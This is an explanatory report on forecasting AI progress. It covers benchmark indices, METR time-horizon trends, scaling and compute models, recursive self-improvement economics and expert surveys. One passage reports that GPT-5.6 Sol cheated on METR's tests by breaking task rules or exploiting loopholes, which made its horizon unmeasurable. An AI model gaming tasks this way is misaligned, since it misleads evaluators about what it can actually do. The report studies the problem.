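Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), avoids reliance on a single set of tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, in work that Google DeepMind paid for and helped to write. They give every AI model *m* a capability *C* and every benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assume that

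score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*_b (*C*_m − *D*_b))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but a third model can link them if it was scored on benchmarks used for each. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Since only differences count in the formula, they fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

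GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. Although the fit uses no dates, the capability of the leading models rises in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The scores also track METR's horizons fairly well, and Ho and colleagues derive a conversion from one to the other:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

By this formula, 0.55 units a year means the horizon doubles about every four months. That isn't independent support for METR's trend, because the formula was fitted to METR's own horizons.

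Extending the line gives about 4.4 units in October 2028, which Ho and colleagues translate into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, not working weeks, since the formula converts 4.4 units to about 1,900 hours. That is close to a year of full-time human work and falls between the two slower lines in the table above.

Ho and colleagues also backtested their method by fitting a line to the data available at the start of September 2024 and comparing it with the following year's data. The line was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models, which work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, arrived that month. They deliberately chose about the worst date for their method, so the small miss is encouraging, but this is one test over one year.

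Later scores allow a rough second test. On Epoch AI's published scale, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 23 points. A line rising by 0.55 units a year from GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have reached about 164 points in September 2026. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167 that month, so the line was again a little low. However, this check uses only three models, and Epoch AI revises the index as it adds benchmarks.

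### Has the line bent upwards?

Two misses in the same direction suggest that progress has sped up. When Ho and colleagues allowed one bend in their trend line, the best fit put it in April 2024, with the slope nearly doubling from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Extending the steeper slope would have given 167 points for September 2026, which is what Epoch AI found. But Ho and colleagues' method also detected acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none, so they recommend using it only to flag changes that deserve a closer look.

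The trend may have bent again since. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) covers a METR study of Anthropic's internal data, published on 5 November. On a benchmark index that Anthropic uses, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate is about 2, and it thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR warns that the index covers only work that is easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

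In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the study's data show the acceleration clearly only when they include models that Anthropic has not released. With public models alone, one could still argue that capabilities jumped once and otherwise kept improving at the same rate. A government that fits its trend line to public releases could miss an acceleration for months.

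### A curve that levels off

Growth can also slow down. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a levelling-off at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A sigmoid looks exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then flattens towards a ceiling. Their best fit put the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

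The sigmoid fits those 15 points far better than METR's line does, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. Much of that advantage arises because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a prediction of double the true horizon has a squared error of 25 if the true horizon is 5 minutes and 14,400 if it is two hours, so the fit depends almost entirely on the newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

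Later models have already exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, here around June 2025. METR's time-horizon estimates from around then were about two hours for OpenAI's o3 and three and a half for GPT-5 on the new suite, which implies a ceiling of roughly four to seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the paper came out, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring.

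Ge and colleagues' main model is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI system's horizon as the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and the reasoning added to it, each following its own sigmoid. When one flattens, the other can keep the horizon growing quickly. They put the inflection point for language models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off.

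The two forecasts should diverge quickly after that. In the year from July 2026, METR's line rises 3.6-fold at the 196-day rate and 17-fold at the 89-day rate, while a curve past its last inflection can at most double, and only if the other part has stopped growing. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, but readings from several models over about a year should show which forecast was closer. For a fair comparison, both sides would need to publish numbers in advance and agree whether to score errors in minutes or in logarithms. The tests would also need long enough tasks, because a suite that runs out of hard tasks can make steady growth look like a plateau.

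Early data can't show whether a capability trend will level off. METR rejects logistic fits because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it also means that years of exponential-looking data can't rule one out. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same criticism.

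Newer results favour continued growth so far. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still on an exponential path. This counts against a plateau in mid-2026, but not against Ge and colleagues' more general claim that progress will level off unless new breakthroughs arrive, because they can attribute any continued growth to a breakthrough.

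### When the tests run out

Estimating a time horizon reliably requires enough tasks of about that length, and Time Horizon 1.1 has few long ones. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR has times from successful human attempts for only five of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the suite "nearly saturated", and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

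METR has shown how much this matters for Claude Opus 4.6. The second row below is an experiment, and each of the others is a defensible way to treat the same test results.

| Treatment of the results | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
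| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, a better performance produces a shorter horizon because of how the curve is fitted. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can accommodate those failures only by becoming shallower. A shallower curve extends further at the long end, where few tasks constrain it, so failures on easy tasks can lengthen the estimated horizon. The single-slope version best predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit, which is some reason to prefer about eight hours to twelve.

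The same weakness affected earlier readings. *How to game the METR plot* points out that for much of 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. The subjects of those tasks were public, so a developer that trained its model on similar work could have raised the model's horizon without meaning to. One of the measure's creators, writing for METR (2026), also thinks many people overstate its precision.

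Models that cheat cause a different kind of failure. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes cheating as breaking the rules of a task or exploiting a loophole in it. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

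- As failures, which is METR's normal rule, they give a horizon of about 11.3 hours, close to that of Opus 4.6.
- As successes, they give more than 270 hours.
- If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours. This removes the data for several of the longest tasks, and R&D World reports a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the fastest rate. None of the three scoring rules is obviously right for a forecaster. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, when it may just have found a shorter route.

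### Saturation and contamination

Ordinary benchmarks also stop showing which model is better once the leading models all score about the same. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and that many leading models have since bunched in the high 80s. An index like the ECI can add harder benchmarks, but only as long as people keep writing them. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them.

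Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, appeared in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions and asked GPT-4 to supply it. GPT-4 gave the right wording 57% of the time, which is hard to explain unless some of the questions were in its training data.

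It is hard to establish whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40% when METR leaves out its public tasks, as would be expected if the model had trained on them. Anthropic told METR that the model had not, and simple checks found no sign that it had memorised them. Most of the difference came from four machine-learning problems, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result. Keeping questions secret doesn't remove every doubt either. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced its own model's score.

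### How quickly a status report ages

In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues published a review that includes a table of indicators for governments to watch. In the table's entry on reasoning, they write that leading models "remain well below expert level" on FrontierMath and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to defeat memorisation. The claim about ARC-AGI-2 is hard to reconcile with an earlier chapter of the same review, which gives scores from 20 February of about 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 70% for Claude Opus 4.6.

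By September the entry on FrontierMath was out of date too. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected the benchmark and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43, but these changes can't explain a rise of this size.

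ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2026. People can solve all of its tasks, but the best leading model scored 0.5% at release. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working memory. A plan based on the April table would have been about as wrong as possible on mathematics within five months. Anyone quoting the September scores would still need to specify which software was used with the model.

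### Clean tasks and real work

Even an accurate trend line describes only the kind of work tested. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. Its study of other domains, including self-driving and general computer use, found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a 12-hour horizon in software does not imply a similar one in logistics or intelligence analysis.

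The November update tested some less clearly defined tasks. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer, but it is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to appear.

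Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend lines with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It finds that models complete much shorter tasks in real research work than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. In OpenAI's internal work, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict. Data on real work are closer to what an employer or a defence ministry wants to know, but they have a bias of their own. If staff give better models harder and vaguer jobs, the success rate can stay flat while the models improve.

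## Do models of compute and research effort forecast better?

A trend line shows how fast a capability has grown but not why. Ho and colleagues warn that their extrapolation to 2028 doesn't account for what drives the trend, so the trend might not hold if those drivers slow down. Causal models estimate a date from growth in the drivers themselves, mainly computing power, better algorithms and research effort.

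### From compute to loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Scaling laws are formulas for how the loss falls as training grows. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, together with a model called Chinchilla, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still treat it as the basic model:

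*L* = *E* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The two fractions are power laws, so multiplying *N* or *D* by ten always shrinks its fraction by the same factor.

The scaling law published by Hoffmann and colleagues predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens would take about 100 times the compute and lower the predicted loss to 1.81. That reduces the uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of about seven equally likely options to about six.

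Predicting a larger model's loss doesn't show whether it can repair a program or plan a supply route. Loss is an average over all tokens, many of them routine, while a particular skill may depend on only a few. Long tasks also magnify small improvements. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task on 36% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it on 82%. Researchers dispute how often abilities appear abruptly. After the first stage of training, developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for this stage remain largely unpublished.

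Forecasters can relate compute directly to benchmark results without first predicting a model's loss. In Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues find that a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with about 15 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although data since 2024 are scarce. By one common estimate, better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year.

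Multiplying the two rates gives growth in "effective compute" of 12 to 15 times a year, which should add 16 to 18 index points. The index has recently risen by about 16. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because analysts usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement left over after accounting for compute.

### Biological Anchors

Older forecasts compared computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, was much more elaborate. She estimated:

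1. how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with the algorithms of 2020
2. how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount
3. how fast the price of compute would fall
4. how much a developer would be willing to spend on one training run.

In Cotra's model, transformative AI becomes possible in the year when a developer can afford the required compute. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, partly because she had come to think of transformative AI as AI that can automate research and development, which is a lower bar.

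The first estimate was by far the least certain. Cotra's anchors ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, for the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood, to about 10⁴¹, for that done by all nervous systems over the history of evolution. But because compute grows exponentially, such errors shift the forecast date less than their size suggests. If effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, raising the requirement by a factor of 1,000 delays the date by ln(1,000)/ln(*g*) years.

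| What keeps growing | *g* | Delay from a 1,000-fold higher requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (4.5×) and algorithms (3×) | 13.5 | 2.7 years |
| Compute only | 4.5 | 4.6 years |
| Algorithms only | 3 | 6.3 years |

At the fastest rate, crossing even the whole range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ takes 15 years, so the growth rate matters at least as much as the requirement. The last row may be too optimistic, because Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. If so, algorithmic progress would bring smaller gains once compute stopped growing.

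It is too early to agree with *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) that brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. Moravec's forecast of human-level AI by 2010 was wrong, and two others can't be checked yet. The AI researcher Shane Legg has long given even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted it for 2029.

### When AI speeds up the research

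Cotra treated algorithmic progress as something that happens at its own pace. Tom Davidson's framework of 2023, also for Open Philanthropy, lets AI do some of the research. It rests on a standard equation from growth economics, which in simplified form is

Δ*A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of algorithms, Δ*A* is its improvement in a year and *R* is research effort. If β is above zero, each further percentage gain in *A* takes more effort than the last. As AI takes over research tasks, *R* grows faster than the number of human researchers, so *A* improves faster, which leads to better AI.

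Davidson divided AI research and development into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate 20%. If the gap is a factor of 1,000, developers would cross it in 2.7 years at the fastest rate in the table, and sooner if the automated tasks speed up the rest. A smaller gap would make the change more abrupt. With Davidson's own settings, his model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

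In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within about two years. The new model uses METR's time horizon, instead of a comparison with the brain, to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" needs. This is an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The model then estimates how soon AI will match the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, and how fast AI would improve after that.

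The forecast date for the automated coder depends most on the shape of the time-horizon trend. The group prefers a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon reaches infinity by then whatever its starting value. With a plain exponential, the date forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, is five years later, changing from 2029 to 2034. If the doubling time is four months, the plain exponential gives 2030.

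After full automation, the outcome depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, taste alone does not improve fast enough, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. The group says that data support only some of the settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

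### How the forecasts have moved

With Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone, in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. Corrections to the model contributed more to this shift than events did. The group attributes roughly two of the five years to a smaller effect from AI that only partly automates research, because the old model had mistakenly left out diminishing returns and a bug had exaggerated how much such AI would help. It attributes another year to including the computing power that experiments need, one to slower projected growth in compute and staff, and one to other revised settings.

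By April 2026 the forecasts were getting earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now estimate that the time horizon doubles every four to four and a half months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. On a plain exponential with four-month doublings, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

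In August the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates slightly earlier and made a bigger change to its method. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, so the group added two other starting points, company revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI, and the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. The table varies current uplift and keeps his other two numbers.

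| Current coding uplift | Basis | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer, and became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the settings for all of them, and the group concedes that it may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its views. The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

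### Marking AI 2027

*AI 2027* made unusually many checkable predictions. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, something predicted to take 13 months takes 20. In August the group put the pace at 70–90%, but the two figures are not fully comparable because it had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute.

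The scores differed widely between subjects. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, according to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders. Uplift scored very badly, mostly because the AI Futures Project had overestimated uplift in early 2025. It made that estimate before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In the scenario, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the graders have seen no sign of that.

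This is a respectable start for a scenario that many readers thought wild, but it is weak support for the model. Most of the predictions that have come due cover a period when humans still did most AI research, and someone extending existing trends could have got many of them right. *AI 2027* stands out for its claim that AI would greatly speed up AI research, and it places most of that speedup in 2027.

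### Can the feedback sustain itself?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, show that this doesn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if developers added no more people or chips. The condition is

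return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both seem to triple each year, so the ratio is about 1. The third term comes from Epoch AI's data and is about 6.5 when AI capability is measured in index points. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model that scores one point higher on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

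Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for programmers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, but reaching the 15% threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2–4% a point.

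Their paper also gives a second way to calculate the middle term, using spending. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, the term equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that older studies put at 0.15 to 0.3. For the term to reach 0.15, companies would then have to spend at least half the budget on running AI researchers. No outsider knows the actual share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but that share may have started near zero.

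Both routes suggest that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, but the first depends on a disputed estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold growth each year, but they also list one of tenfold growth. Using the tenfold estimate in their formula doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% from Anthropic's survey. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect to be rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

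Fast progress would not show whether AI research has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and can also accelerate without becoming self-amplifying. If companies share improvements, the whole field can cross the threshold for self-amplification while each company on its own remains below it.

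Companies mostly publish figures on how much their researchers use AI. Anthropic's September 2026 automation index reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

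Results have changed much less. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its overall progress. Naam objects that an intelligence explosion ought to be visible by now, and he sees no sign of one in OpenAI's data on real research work. METR found an acceleration in Anthropic's models, which weakens his case, although more compute or better training data could also have caused it.

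One direct test of AI agents on a well-defined research problem used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. So far, 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each trying to improve an already highly optimised version, and that their contributions were small. People had needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, for each 1% gain.

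Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents that do research to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up at first and then slows down again. Early gains from automated research may therefore be little help in predicting later ones, unless each new generation of agents can also solve harder problems.

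### Few outside checks

Forecasters can use causal models to answer questions that they cannot answer by extending a trend line. The August version of the AI Futures model simulates the training of the leading AI system, so a government can use it to estimate how long a limit on compute would delay an automated coder. Two forecasters whose dates differ by five years can also use causal models to find out whether they disagree about how fast compute will grow, how useful AI is to researchers or how hard it is to find new ideas.

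There is no good evidence yet that models of compute and research effort forecast more accurately. A causal model that uses METR's trend as an input inherits the trend's errors and adds its own assumptions. The corrections of December 2025 moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder by almost five years, about as much as any dispute over how to draw the trend line.

Sarma and colleagues found that influential models of this kind lack independent validation and called for scrutiny like that in climate modelling. Most of the outside work has come from a few interested people. A blogger called titotal published a detailed critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model, and a researcher at METR built a simplified version of the AI Futures model. The simplified version is a useful check on the reasoning, but not a fully independent one, because the AI Futures model already relied on METR's measurements.

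Anyone can rerun a forecasting model with different settings, but finding the right ones takes data that AI companies keep private, including the compute used for recent AI models and how companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and AI. An especially important question is whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. Attempts to measure the trade-off between researchers and compute from outside the companies have been inconclusive.

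Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much staff and compute each research team gets, then compare the teams' progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

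## What do expert surveys and forecasting tournaments add?

The AI Futures Project describes many of the settings in its model as intuitive guesses. Surveys and tournaments also collect guesses, but from hundreds or thousands of people, and tournament organisers score them against what happened. Scores on political questions that closed within about a year made it possible to identify good forecasters and learn how others can improve. In the few forecasts about AI that have been scored, forecasters mostly underestimated progress, although not of every kind.

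### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run nearly the same survey four times. Her team asks researchers who have published at leading machine-learning venues when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible. AI Impacts defines HLMI strictly, as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Responses | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
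|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21% of those invited) | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%), of which AI Impacts analysed 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the next two. AI Impacts published the latest results only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). By then the answers, which predated GPT-5, were 21 months old.

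Some respondents name the years by which they think the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others give probabilities for fixed years. To calculate these dates, AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. People often call the dates medians, although they are not the middle respondent's answer. The averaged curve is very wide, and in 2023 it gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, assuming nothing disrupts scientific progress.

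The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the next survey, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also surveyed researchers from six publication venues instead of two, which could account for part of the change. The next round brought the date forward by another five years. Forecasters who use their information well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to name an earlier date next year, they have reason to name it now. Two large moves in the same direction are only weak evidence that researchers had reacted too slowly.

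### Every task or every occupation

The last column of the table is much harder to explain. In 2023 the researchers expected full automation of labour to become feasible 69 years after HLMI. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI.

In the survey question that produced the 2116 date for full automation, reproduced in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. This rules out Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that the date is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

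AI Impacts assigned people to the two questions at random, so the gap between their answers, which was 56 years in the latest round, must come mainly from the questions and not from the people. The 774 people asked about full automation had first estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had thought of an occupation that would be among the last to go. This probably drew their attention to the jobs that are hardest to automate, whereas "every task" is abstract enough for people to overlook them. AI Impacts has not tested that explanation, and Portfolio reports that the researchers still do not know why the gap is so large.

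Quoting only 2047 leaves out 2116, the researchers' answer to nearly the same question. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two answers and reporting a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range is too wide to guide most decisions, but it represents the researchers' views better than a single year does.

### Who answers

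People who work on AGI tend to expect it sooner, so the choice of experts affects the forecast date. In a well-known survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited AI researchers, and 72 had attended a conference on AGI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three conferences for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) and found that those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates with less uncertainty.

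AI Impacts takes more care than most over this problem. Its invitations mention "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and it pays respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods compares people who responded in 2023 with those who did not. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who responded expected HLMI earlier than the rest. A fully representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

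Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. A sample with more company staff would probably give even earlier dates. It is less clear that those dates would be more accurate, because company staff see unreleased models but also have a financial and reputational stake in fast progress.

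AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It gives a better reason for running the surveys, which is to find out what researchers believe. Before the surveys, people could claim that nobody working in AI worried about its long-term risks.

### Ninety-five older predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters put it 15 to 25 years in the future. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those that were still open. A prediction about twenty years out is near enough to interest an audience, but few people will remember to check it after that long.

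Sarma and colleagues call this pattern moving-horizon bias and warn that the evidence for it is limited. The 95 predictions came from people who chose to publish a date, and who may differ from researchers who answer surveys. The AI Impacts results also don't fit a horizon that recedes by a year every year, because the HLMI date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. But the forecasts in the last two rounds were 24 and 18 years ahead, in the same range where many failed predictions clustered.

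### What the intelligence agencies' tournament established

The best evidence that forecasting skill exists comes from a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Several university-led teams answered the same set of about 500 questions on world affairs. Typical questions were whether a leader would lose office or a country would test a missile by a certain date.

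The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament easily. It recruited thousands of volunteers and assigned them at random to different working conditions, so its results show what caused people to improve. Less than an hour of training in probability, including the use of base rates, made forecasts roughly 10% more accurate. People who shared information and argued in teams forecast more accurately than people who worked alone.

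Each year the organisers also put the most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Most kept their lead the following year. If they had only been lucky, they would have fallen back towards the average. The project combined everyone's forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records, and moved the resulting probability towards 0 or 1, whichever was nearer.

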